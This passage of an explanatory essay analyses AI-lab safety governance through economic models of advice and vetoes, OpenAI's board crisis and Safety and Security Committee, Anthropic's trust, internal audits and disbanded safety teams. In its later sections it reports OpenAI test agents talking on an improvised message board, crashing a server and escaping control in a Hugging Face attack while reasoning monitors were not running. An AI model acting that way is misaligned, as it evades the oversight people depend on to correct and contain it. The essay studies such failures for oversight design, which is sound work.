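- "High" means anything above 0.47, and leadership sets them at 0.73.

In most cases, the team no longer gains by exaggerating because the next step up is too large. If the danger is 0.40, for example, the team wants precautions of 0.45. Reporting "medium" results in precautions 0.15 too low, but reporting "high" would make them 0.28 too high, so the team truthfully reports "medium".

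The team must be indifferent between the two neighbouring warnings at each cut-off, which makes each interval 4b (here 0.2) wider than the one below it. The three widths are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, so a fourth interval would not fit. "High" covers more than half the scale, and leadership cannot tell a danger of 0.5 from one of 0.95. A team known for its caution can thus report low danger quite precisely but high danger only vaguely. Even so, the three warnings reduce leadership's expected squared error by about 81 per cent compared with no advice.

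The outcome is much worse with b = 0.25. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the cut-off between two messages as (1 − 4b)/2, which is zero at this value, so the team would rather say "high" than "low" whenever there is any danger. Leadership hears the same alarm about every model, learns nothing and sets precautions at 0.5 each time. The team might be well informed and right to worry about Kestrel, but its warning would still have no effect.

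### Evidence and thresholds change the result

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this approach with one that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose b is still 0.25, but Kestrel's evaluators can hand over logs of attacks that got past the filter, and leadership can check them.

If leadership responded to silence with precautions of 0.5, the team would show its evidence whenever the danger was above 0.5. Leadership would then infer from silence that the danger was at most 0.5 and set precautions of only 0.25, so the team would show its evidence whenever the danger was above 0.25. The same reasoning repeats until the team discloses everything. With verifiable evidence, leadership therefore learns the exact danger instead of nothing, although the two sides disagree as much as before.

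This works only if leadership knows that the team has results to show. If the test period was shortened, silence might just mean that the evaluators have not finished. Some concerns, such as a suspicion that a model is hiding its aims, may also give staff little to log. Safety cases, which OpenAI introduced in 2026, could help by requiring staff to attach evidence to each claim, but they don't help when no one has that evidence.

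A company can also fix its possible responses before the report arrives. In a model by Li and Li (2013), the superior can commit only to a restricted set of decisions before hearing the adviser's report. Suppose leadership allows itself just two levels of precaution for Kestrel, 0.31 and 0.69. A team with b = 0.25 then prefers the lower level whenever the danger is below 0.25, so its reports of "low" and "high" are informative again. Leadership's expected squared error falls to 58 per cent of what it would be with no advice.

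To get this information, leadership has to accept more precaution than it wants. It would like to set precautions at about 0.13 after hearing "low" and about 0.63 after hearing "high", but both permitted levels are higher. Li and Li find more generally that every decision the superior keeps leans towards the adviser's preference. The team can admit that a model is fairly harmless because leadership cannot respond by dropping nearly all the safeguards.

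If leadership can reopen the thresholds after reading the report, the team will expect this, and its warnings will become uninformative again. Flexible wording in a safety framework, such as OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, might therefore make staff less candid with executives. The size of this effect depends on how far the team's aims diverge from leadership's, which can't be learned from any framework.

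### The case for a veto

The proposal to give safety leads a veto dates from December 2023, when OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework. Critics wanted the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the testing team, as well as the board, to be able to block a release.

One reason to give the head of safety a veto is that a dangerous model is then approved only if both the head of safety and the chief executive make a mistake. If each would wrongly approve one dangerous model in five, only one in twenty-five would get past both. But a veto also blocks more safe models. If each would wrongly refuse one safe model in ten, together they would refuse nineteen in a hundred. Each further veto-holder, such as another organisation in a joint project, would add to these refusals. These calculations assume that the veto-holders' errors are independent, which is doubtful if they read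 the same report.

A second reason, from the economic models, is that leadership may do better by its own standards if it gives up some control. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a superior prefers to hand a decision to a better-informed subordinate rather than ask for his advice, as long as their conflict is small relative to her uncertainty. In the worked example with b = 0.05, leadership has 3 per cent of the error it would have without advice if it lets the team set precautions, and 19 per cent if it listens to the three warnings. With b = 0.25, the figures are 75 and 100 per cent. Aghion and Tirole add that the right to decide gives a subordinate more reason to investigate.

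This result concerns the whole decision, whereas a veto lets the head of safety refuse Kestrel but not redesign it. Dessein also found that a superior who delegates usually does worse if she keeps a veto, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This counts against a veto for the head of safety if she is treated as the superior and the product group proposes launches. However, in Marino's model (*Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, 2007), a veto works better than delegation if it makes the subordinate hold back low-quality proposals that he would otherwise have made. Kestrel's engineers might repair the filter in April because they expect a refusal in May. But Dessein and Marino both assume that the veto holder knows less than the proposer, and the head of safety may know more about a model's dangers.

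The third reason for a veto does not depend on leadership's own interest. In Sobel and Crawford's example, b measures how far leadership and the team disagree, but the mathematics doesn't show which side is mistaken. If Kestrel could harm people who have no say in the launch, the level of precaution best for everyone may be closer to the team's ideal than to leadership's. A veto then protects those people from a decision that suits the company.

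### Appointments, information and blame

Opponents of a veto can point out that it affects who gets the job, because a chief executive subject to a veto will look for someone unlikely to use it. The realistic choice may therefore be between a compliant manager with a veto and an independent scientist without one. A scientist who notices the fault in Kestrel's filter and can only argue for a delay may still do more good than a manager who could stop the launch but sees no reason to.

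One reply is that someone other than the chief executive should appoint the veto-holder. Limiting a team to advice also doesn't stop leadership from choosing agreeable people, since OpenAI's leadership already appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The temptation to do so is surely stronger, though, when the person appointed can block a launch. Some agreement with leadership is useful because it allows more informative warnings, but a veto-holder who never disagrees adds nothing.

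A veto may also reduce what engineers tell the head of safety. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate volunteers information only if the share of his best outcome he can expect when his superior gets her own way (β) is greater than his chance of learning the facts himself (e). An engineer who usually understands his product (e = 0.9) but expects only 0.4 of his best outcome from the head of safety (β = 0.4) would keep quiet. If her refusals were so narrow and predictable that β rose to 0.95, he would tell her what he knows.

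The veto itself offers a partial remedy. Aghion and Tirole show in their footnote about payoffs that if one of the possible projects would be harmful, and a subordinate can prove that his is not that one, an uninformed superior can get that proof by withholding approval until he provides it. Kestrel's head of safety could refuse to sign until the engineers showed that the filter worked. An adviser could complain that evidence was missing, but the launch might go ahead anyway. This is probably the best argument for a veto, but it depends on having tests that can rule out serious harm.

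Blame for delay is harder to deal with. Everyone at the company can see that Kestrel is two weeks late and who held it up, but nobody can identify any attack that the delay prevented. A veto-holder may come to approve doubtful releases to protect her standing, and the chief executive can cite her signature if one goes wrong. The company could require both of them to sign and give written reasons, so that neither could leave the responsibility to the other. Legal liability might also make the veto-holder fear a bad approval as much as a delay. Aghion and Tirole describe a view among legal scholars that a superior with direct power to intervene should share liability for harm to third parties, and on that view a head of safety with a veto could be liable for harm from a release she approved.

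### What the models leave out

The finding that a team with b = 0.25 can convey nothing does not hold if messages sometimes get garbled. Blume and colleagues show that some communication is then possible for values of b up to 0.5. Because a reassuring message might be an error, leadership takes more precautions after receiving one than it otherwise would, so the team has less reason to withhold reassurance. Blume and colleagues also review versions of the model in which the receiver is unsure of the sender's bias, lying is costly, some senders are always honest or the two sides talk more than once. Most of these give the receiver more information than the original model does, and they resemble a workplace more closely. For example, colleagues of a head of safety who has judged ten launches can compare her earlier warnings with what happened.

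Other omissions make the models too optimistic. Crawford and Sobel's sender knows the truth exactly, and Aghion and Tirole's subordinate learns either everything or nothing. Real evaluators have partial results and disagree about what they mean, so even an honest report may mislead leadership. Crawford and Sobel also leave out deadlines, so their model cannot show how a rival's upcoming launch might make leadership less willing to wait for better evidence.

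Both models also assume that leadership cannot dismiss and replace the adviser. Unless the board or the head of safety's contract prevents it, a real chief executive may be able to dismiss her on 21 May, the day after her evaluators find the fault, and appoint someone who will approve Kestrel by 1 June.

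## Boards, trustees and internal auditors

The chief executive who can dismiss Kestrel's head of safety normally answers to a board of directors. The board could keep her in her post, order him to repair the filter, or replace him. To enforce her judgement, the board needs a legal right that he cannot cancel. It also has to learn about the filter before 1 June, preferably from someone other than the chief executive. Finally, the directors have to be able to halt a launch without losing their staff, funding or seats, or they could use that right once at most.

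### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive. The board governed a nonprofit that controlled the commercial company, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this hindered their oversight, but they gave no examples.

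Microsoft soon offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman was back by 22 November. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, kept his seat.

Helen Toner, one of the three who left, gave the board's reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information from the directors for years, including his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that they learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also accused him of misinforming them about the company's safety procedures. The journalist Keach Hagey later reported that he had claimed the joint safety board with Microsoft had approved more GPT-4 features than it had.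 On this account, the directors could not supervise Altman because he controlled the information they received.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and reached a different view. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about product safety or the pace of development. They concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, rejected Toner's claims and wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

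Neither side denies that OpenAI's board was entitled to dismiss Sam Altman, but the staff did not accept the decision. Employees had a financial reason to oppose the directors, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors also did not explain their drastic decision, so even an employee who cared more about safety than about the share sale had little basis for defending it. The employees may have corrected a bad decision. Even so, the board could not enforce its formal authority against nearly all the staff and the largest investor.

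The crisis is weaker evidence about safety vetoes, because the board did not block a model. Dismissing the chief executive would be too drastic a way to get Kestrel's filter fixed, and few engineers would resign over a two-week delay. OpenAI next gave a few directors the narrower power to block a model.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The new board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024. The directors on it were Taylor, D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman, the executive it was supposed to check. The SSC was at first an advisory body, with 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board.

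In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Its other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Altman left the committee. Company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee could, "along with the full board", delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. That phrase left unclear whether the four members could delay a release if the other directors disagreed.

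OpenAI also promised an integrated framework of launch criteria that the SSC would approve. Seven months later, version 2 of the Preparedness Framework instead gave leadership the authority to approve changes to the framework.

The SSC's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object if OpenAI met a list of conditions. The SSC's central power is to require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI's signed memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*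 (2025) describe this power in almost the same words.

Under these terms, the SSC could stop Kestrel without showing that anyone had broken the safety framework. OpenAI also agreed with California to give the committee, by contract, "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. If the contract works as the phrase suggests, a launch must wait for the SSC to finish its review, whereas the chief executive can go ahead without waiting for the internal Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI has not published the contract, and Not For Private Gain points out that the company has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell what needs the committee's approval.

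The strongest measure in both texts is halting a release. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, when there was no release to halt. The SSC also oversees model development, and its demands for safety measures could presumably cover a test environment, but neither text says that it can stop a training run or an evaluation.

The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. For Kestrel, a director could not properly count lost sales against a two-week delay, but he could still argue that falling behind a careless rival would harm the mission. Anthropic used a similar argument when it withdrew its pledge to pause.

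### The chair and the other members

The chair of the SSC must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the company's. The current chair, Zico Kolter, can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees without a vote, and he receives the same information as its directors. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reported in November 2025 that the committee's other three members also sat on the company's board, so most of the people who could halt a model were directors of the company that wanted to sell it.

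The California memorandum gives the chair no fixed term or protection from removal. The nonprofit's directors, nearly all of whom also serve on the company's board, could probably replace him. OpenAI must warn California before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require a warning when the members change. A new chair might count as a significant governance change, which OpenAI must report to Delaware.

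If OpenAI and California disagree about the memorandum, the San Francisco Superior Court decides. The memorandum applies only to those two parties. A safety researcher whom the SSC ignored could complain to the attorney general, but probably could not sue to enforce it.

### Has the committee ever overruled management?

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter offered no such evidence at the time. He told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the SSC already had, and declined to say whether the SSC had ever halted a release.

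Kolter testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, the SSC twice "formally requested a delay of models". At other times it asked for more data before its final review, and the wait delayed the model. Kolter said that management had not pushed back.

This is the best public evidence that the SSC affects releases, and it partly answers Weissman. But management agreed to both requests, so it does not show the committee overruling anyone. Managers may have agreed because they knew the SSC could compel them, in which case its formal power worked without being used. Or the requests may have been for short delays that nobody minded. OpenAI has not released the dates, models or reasons, which would help to decide between these explanations.

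The committee seems to be limited more by its access to information than by its legal powers. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign in September 2026 that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General requires the company to supply the nonprofit with the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. But staff on loan from the company would still have careers there. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

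The Hugging Face attack shows what warnings a committee in this position might miss. OpenAI's AI agents had been communicating on an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later, shortly before the attack. It is not public whether anyone told the SSC about these warnings in time. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

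### Changes in 2026

In July, OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. Each runs a company that is a large enough customer to appear on OpenAI's website. Not For Private Gain considers this a possible conflict of interest. In September, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC. Because he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, his appointment appears to meet another condition of the 2025 agreements, which gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board.

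A day after joining, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, as Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By starting with a public warning, he showed some independence and made it awkward for management to remove him soon afterwards, though he has only one vote on the committee.

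California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee the company, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The attorney general alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. A company spokesperson replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major developer has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The claims Xinhua describes rest on unfair competition and public nuisance law, not on the 2025 agreement, so a court may rule on OpenAI's testing without deciding what the SSC should have known or done.

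### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust influences Anthropic by choosing directors. In September 2023, Anthropic described it as five people with no financial stake in the company. Its special class of shares lets it elect and remove part of the board, starting with one seat and rising to a majority within four years. Anthropic picked the first trustees, including Christiano, who left in 2024. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the chief executive cannot simply appoint friendlier ones. The Trust elected the software executive Jay Kreps to the board in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025.

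The trustees have no vote on releasing a model, although the May 2025 policy let them see the reports first. If they thought Kestrel's filter was inadequate, they could have complained to the directors or replaced the ones they had elected, but they could not have stopped the launch. Stelling and colleagues note that the board approved changes to the policy and the trustees had only a right to be consulted. Trustees who wanted to keep the pledge to pause could not have vetoed its withdrawal in February 2026.

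A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also alter the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, under "failsafe" provisions that Anthropic described in 2023. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, argued in 2024 that the Trust might be powerless, because Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the supermajority. If a few large investors could abolish the Trust, trustees would hesitate to offend them.

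In its defence, Anthropic said that the structure was an experiment that might need correction, and that the required majority rises as the Trust gains seats. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told *TIME* in 2024 that Amazon and Google, two of its largest investors, held no voting shares and so would not count towards the supermajority. This is a good answer to the fear that those two companies control the Trust, but without the supermajority figure, outsiders cannot work out how many founders, employees and other investors would have to agree.

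### Internal audit and the three lines

OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trustees both rely on reports that company staff write for them. Banks and other large businesses have the same problem, and they deal with it by employing internal auditors, who belong to the organisation but report directly to its board. The auditing profession explains their place with the "three lines" model.

The people in the first line run the activity and manage its risks. At Kestrel's developer, these are the engineers who build the model and the product managers who sell it. Specialists in the second line set standards, monitor the engineers and challenge their decisions, as the head of safety does when she reviews the launch. Internal auditors form the third line and check the work of the first two. An auditor would check whether the evaluators ran the tests they reported and whether the head of safety's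 objection reached the board unaltered, but she would not decide whether to release Kestrel.

Safety teams don't fit neatly into this scheme. The staff who build Kestrel's filter manage a risk directly, so they belong to the first line even if their job titles include "safety". If they also write the report on how well the filter works, nobody in the second line has checked their work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both approves deployments and oversees compliance, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether he belongs to the first or second line.

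### What twelve frameworks promise

Their study, which first appeared in December 2025, measured how far developers had adopted such arrangements on paper. A company scored 0 per cent on a criterion if its safety framework didn't mention it, 50 for a moderately detailed commitment with important gaps, and 100 for an exemplary one, with four other grades in between. Hedged commitments scored lower than firm ones. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked the scores for consistency. The scores are matters of judgement, but the reviewers published their reasons and supporting quotations for all 780.

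| Arrangement | Where it fits | Highest score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee overseeing risk | Board | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%; nine at 10% or below |
| Further oversight body outside the board | Above or beside the board | Anthropic, 75% | Google DeepMind 10%; ten at 0% |
| Executive risk officer | Usually second line | Anthropic, 75% | Three at 25%; eight at 0% |
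| Staff who can challenge management | Second line | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | Seven at 10% or below |
| Central team coordinating risk management | Second line | NVIDIA, 50% | All at 25% or below |
| Internal audit | Third line | Microsoft, 50% | G42 and Anthropic 25%; seven at 0% |

Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50 per cent for describing how the company decides whether to proceed. The frameworks are much weaker on who checks that decision. Anthropic had the highest total for governance, at 49 per cent, followed by G42, an Abu Dhabi company, at 38 and OpenAI at 35. SaferAI, where the reviewers worked, had helped to write G42's framework. The study discloses this, but it is a reason to treat G42's marks with some caution.

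OpenAI's score of 90 per cent for its board committee also shows the limits of the method. The score is based on the Preparedness Framework's short passage on the SSC. The reviewers did not examine whether the committee has its own staff or whether its members also sit on the company's board, and they warn that their criteria test whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. The framework does not mention the power to halt releases that OpenAI confirmed in October 2025, so it understates the SSC's legal authority.

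Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance is weak mainly because companies have not adopted existing practices. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have used risk committees and internal auditors for decades, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks of frontier models. This explanation is plausible, and it makes the zeros for internal audit harder to excuse. But some of the best individual commitments come from companies that are not at the frontier, and they may find it easier to promise checks they seldom have to apply.

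### Designing an internal audit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses what to audit, who should do it, how often, and what the auditors may see. It also compares three levels at which auditors could examine a developer. The ratings are the authors' own assessments and do not come from a trial.

| Level | What an auditor might check about Kestrel | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
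|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether the hacking tests reflect its real abilities, and whether the filter withstands attack | Quickly | High | High |
| System | Whether monitoring and access controls cover the unreleased model | At a moderate rate | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the objection reached the people entitled to decide, and who overrode it | Slowly | Low | Low |

Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about danger, but attackers keep finding new ways around safeguards, and a sound filter doesn't stop a thief from copying the model's weights. Gomez and colleagues therefore see more lasting value in the other two levels, especially as safety comes to depend on how the company operates. The Hugging Face attack supports their view. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors of the models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations" involved. An auditor who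 compared the company's monitoring policy with the tests under way might have noticed the gap without understanding much about the model.

Audits of governance place little burden on a company, partly because they interfere so little with its decisions. An auditor who discovers in October that the chief executive ignored the head of safety in May cannot undo Kestrel's release. Her report could still lead the board to change the procedure before the next model, or to ask why it had not heard about the objection.

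A developer could employ the auditors itself, hire an outside firm, or do both. Employees are less likely to leak secrets, but colleagues and outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm is more credible, but using one means more people handle sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, with a chief audit executive inside the company who directs the work and brings in specialists. This executive proposes an audit plan, which the board approves. Gomez and colleagues also cite an earlier concern that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. If the chief executive could dismiss the chief audit executive or set her pay, she would be as exposed to pressure as the head of safety.

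OpenAI would also have to decide which board receives the auditors' findings. The company's board must have an audit and risk committee of independent directors, but the nonprofit's SSC has authority over safety. Kolter may attend the audit committee's meetings, but the SSC would be better informed if the auditors reported to it directly.

Audits are hard to time because frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days. A yearly audit would miss most of the period when a given model could be corrected, since three more might follow before the auditors returned. Continuous checks would keep up but would constantly interrupt engineers and safety staff. Gomez and colleagues recommend different frequencies for different subjects. Lines of authority change slowly enough for a yearly review, but filters need frequent testing, and an incident may call for an immediate audit.

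The auditors also need more than policies and organisation charts. Those documents could confirm that Kestrel's developer has a review procedure, but a decoupled company would easily pass that test. Internal reports would show how the controls are meant to work, and interviews and incident records would show whether people follow them. To check a disputed test result, the auditors would need the model's logs and perhaps its code. Each step gives the board better evidence but adds another opportunity for a leak. The paper's suggested compromises include matching access to the task, setting time limits, and having auditors inspect the most sensitive material in a secure room.

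## Reporting lines, budgets and the closing of safety teams

The head of safety at Kestrel's developer deals with her boss every week, while auditors might visit once a year. Her boss sets her pay, decides how many evaluators she can hire and tells her which work comes first. Developers organize safety staff in two main ways. A separate safety team has its own managers, the most senior of whom reports to the chief executive or the board. In an integrated design, the evaluators belong to the research group that trains the model, and the engineers who build its filters belong to the product group that will sell it.

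### Early knowledge or an independent boss

Suppose the researchers decide in January to train Kestrel on a large collection of code that exploits security flaws. An evaluator in their group hears about the plan at a meeting and can ask them to leave out the most dangerous material, which is easy at that stage. A separate team might not find out until May, when the researchers hand over a finished model and the company has already paid for the training and set the launch date.

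But the evaluator in the research group has a manager who is responsible for that launch date. If the evaluator writes that Kestrel isn't ready, the manager can ask him to reconsider or move him to more urgent work.

| | Separate team | Staff inside research and product groups |
|---|---|---|
| When they learn of a decision | At a scheduled review, or when a colleague thinks to tell them | While colleagues are still discussing it |
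| Who sets their pay and priorities | The head of safety, within a budget from the chief executive or board | A research or product manager who also has to deliver the model |
| How colleagues can bypass them | Tell them late, or describe a release as an experiment that needs no review | Give them other work, or settle the disagreement before anyone senior hears of it |

Aghion and Tirole's formula gives a rough idea of the trade-off. In the earlier example with poorly informed executives, doubling an advisory team's chance of knowing the facts raised its control from about 32 to 63 per cent of decisions. Suppose that moving the evaluators into research accounts for the whole improvement. If they then keep half of their warnings to themselves because their manager decides their bonuses, the company is back at 32 per cent. Integration would therefore pay off only if staff still passed on more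 than half of what they learned. (The sum leaves out faults that an evaluator gets fixed in January without having to warn anyone, which may be the main benefit.)

A company can also mix the designs. Kestrel's evaluators could sit with the researchers and attend their meetings, while only the head of safety could set the evaluators' pay or reassign them. Taking instructions from two people would be annoying, but the manager responsible for the launch date could not punish them for an unfavorable report.

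### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

Besides salaries, safety researchers need a lot of computing power, or compute, to test ideas on large models. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, to be led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI hoped to solve the problem within four years. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", as quoted in Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024).

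OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the 20% of computing power the company had promised, according to about six people familiar with the team's work who spoke to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. It received a much smaller amount through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which was reviewed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. The team published a study in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

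It is hard to say how far OpenAI fell short. One of Kahn's sources said the company never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent, and the source gave three possible readings. Assuming OpenAI spread each year's share evenly, each reading implies a different amount of compute that the team should have received in the roughly ten months it existed.

| Reading of the promise | Due in ten months, as a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 |
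|---|---|
| 20% every year for four years | About 17% |
| 5% a year for four years | About 4% |
| 1% or 2% a year for three years, then the rest | Between 0.8% and 1.7% |

A later investigation by *The New Yorker* put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent of compute, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. If that percentage and the promise are measured against the same total, OpenAI broke the promise on the first two readings and was on schedule under the third. Under the third reading, nearly all the compute would come in the final year, but OpenAI closed the team more than two years before that year began. Other safety staff could have inherited the remainder, but nobody outside the company could check, because OpenAI had set no unit, timetable or responsible officer.

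Kahn's sources were anonymous and probably sympathetic to the team, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. But the sources agree on the main point, and Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Five sources said the problem worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, and nobody else on the team had enough standing to win arguments over chips. One source disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start.

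The refusals don't prove that OpenAI's leaders were hostile to safety research. TechBriefly (2026) reported that they had also denied or cut funding for researchers working on things other than language models, and that the company's image and video generation teams were short of resources. Superalignment may have lost resources to the main product for the same reason these groups did. However, the promise of 20 per cent was supposed to protect the team from that competition.

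OpenAI used the same percentage again in August 2026, when it said that new safety monitoring added about 20 per cent to its compute costs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This compute is added to each training run, so nobody has to request it, and the amount grows if the company trains larger models. Tying funding to an activity in this way protects it much better than promising it to a team. But the funding covers only the monitoring of models that OpenAI is already running, and a researcher who wanted to study how to control future models would still have to request compute.

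### Leike's resignation and the end of Superalignment

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the team's work would become part of OpenAI's broader research.

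Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that the company had to keep raising the standard of its safety work. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities", by which they meant more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. This position is scientifically respectable, since researchers can learn things from a real model that they would not have guessed. It also affects who gets resources. The product group needs tests of the next release in order to launch it, so that work has support inside the company. No launch depends on research into controlling a model that doesn't exist yet, so that research needs a powerful supporter, and Superalignment had lost both of its leaders within days.

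Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI in April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities across most kinds of work, remained. He didn't think those who left had coordinated and described them as "individually giving up". His count is a critic's estimate and depends on whom one includes. If it is roughly right, OpenAI lost far more safety capacity through resignations than through the formal closure, which in principle kept all 25 people at work.

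### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI. He had advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were ready for AGI, and he wrote on leaving that neither OpenAI nor any other developer was ready. OpenAI closed his AGI Readiness team and moved its staff elsewhere. Later that autumn, a former colleague in policy research also left, citing the closure as one reason.

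Altman had announced another team, Mission Alignment, the month before, and it lasted about 16 months. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist".

A list of closed safety teams is weak evidence of how much safety work a company has stopped doing, because the teams may have done different jobs. At OpenAI, Superalignment had 25 people trying to solve a technical problem with a fifth of the company's chips. Mission Alignment had seven people who, according to Platformer, promoted OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit humanity. Their work was worthwhile but did not replace Superalignment's, although The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls Mission Alignment its successor, which makes the closures look like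 one long retreat. The AGI Readiness staff mostly gave advice on policy.

Closing a safety team can matter even if every employee stays, because its leader no longer has a reason to ask for money and chips, and colleagues lose a place to take concerns. Suppose Kestrel's developer had closed its evaluation team in April and moved one tester to the coding group and another to the group that builds filters. The first would know that Kestrel can break into software, and the second would know that the filter misses one attack in five. Both might finish all their assigned work, but neither would be responsible for connecting the two facts.

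### Research and safety under one vice-president

OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving. Maxwell Zeff of Wired, who saw an internal memo, wrote that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose job expanded from vice-president of research and head of alignment to vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in the newsletter aidatumpoint. If so, a warning from Jain's staff would normally pass through two people responsible for research, Glaese and Chen, before reaching Altman.

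Chen wrote in the memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and that the time between releases had "come down greatly", which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Zeff that safety needed to be part of model development, "with an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

His argument is strongest for faults that come from training. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 that same week and reported that it showed worrying kinds of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. The people who choose the training data and rewards can best correct such behaviour, while a separate team that finds it a week before launch can only report it. The merger also put an alignment specialist in charge of both fields, so one could see it as a promotion for safety. OpenAI's critics would find it harder to object if Glaese had gained control over the training schedule,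 but we can't tell from her new title alone whether she did.

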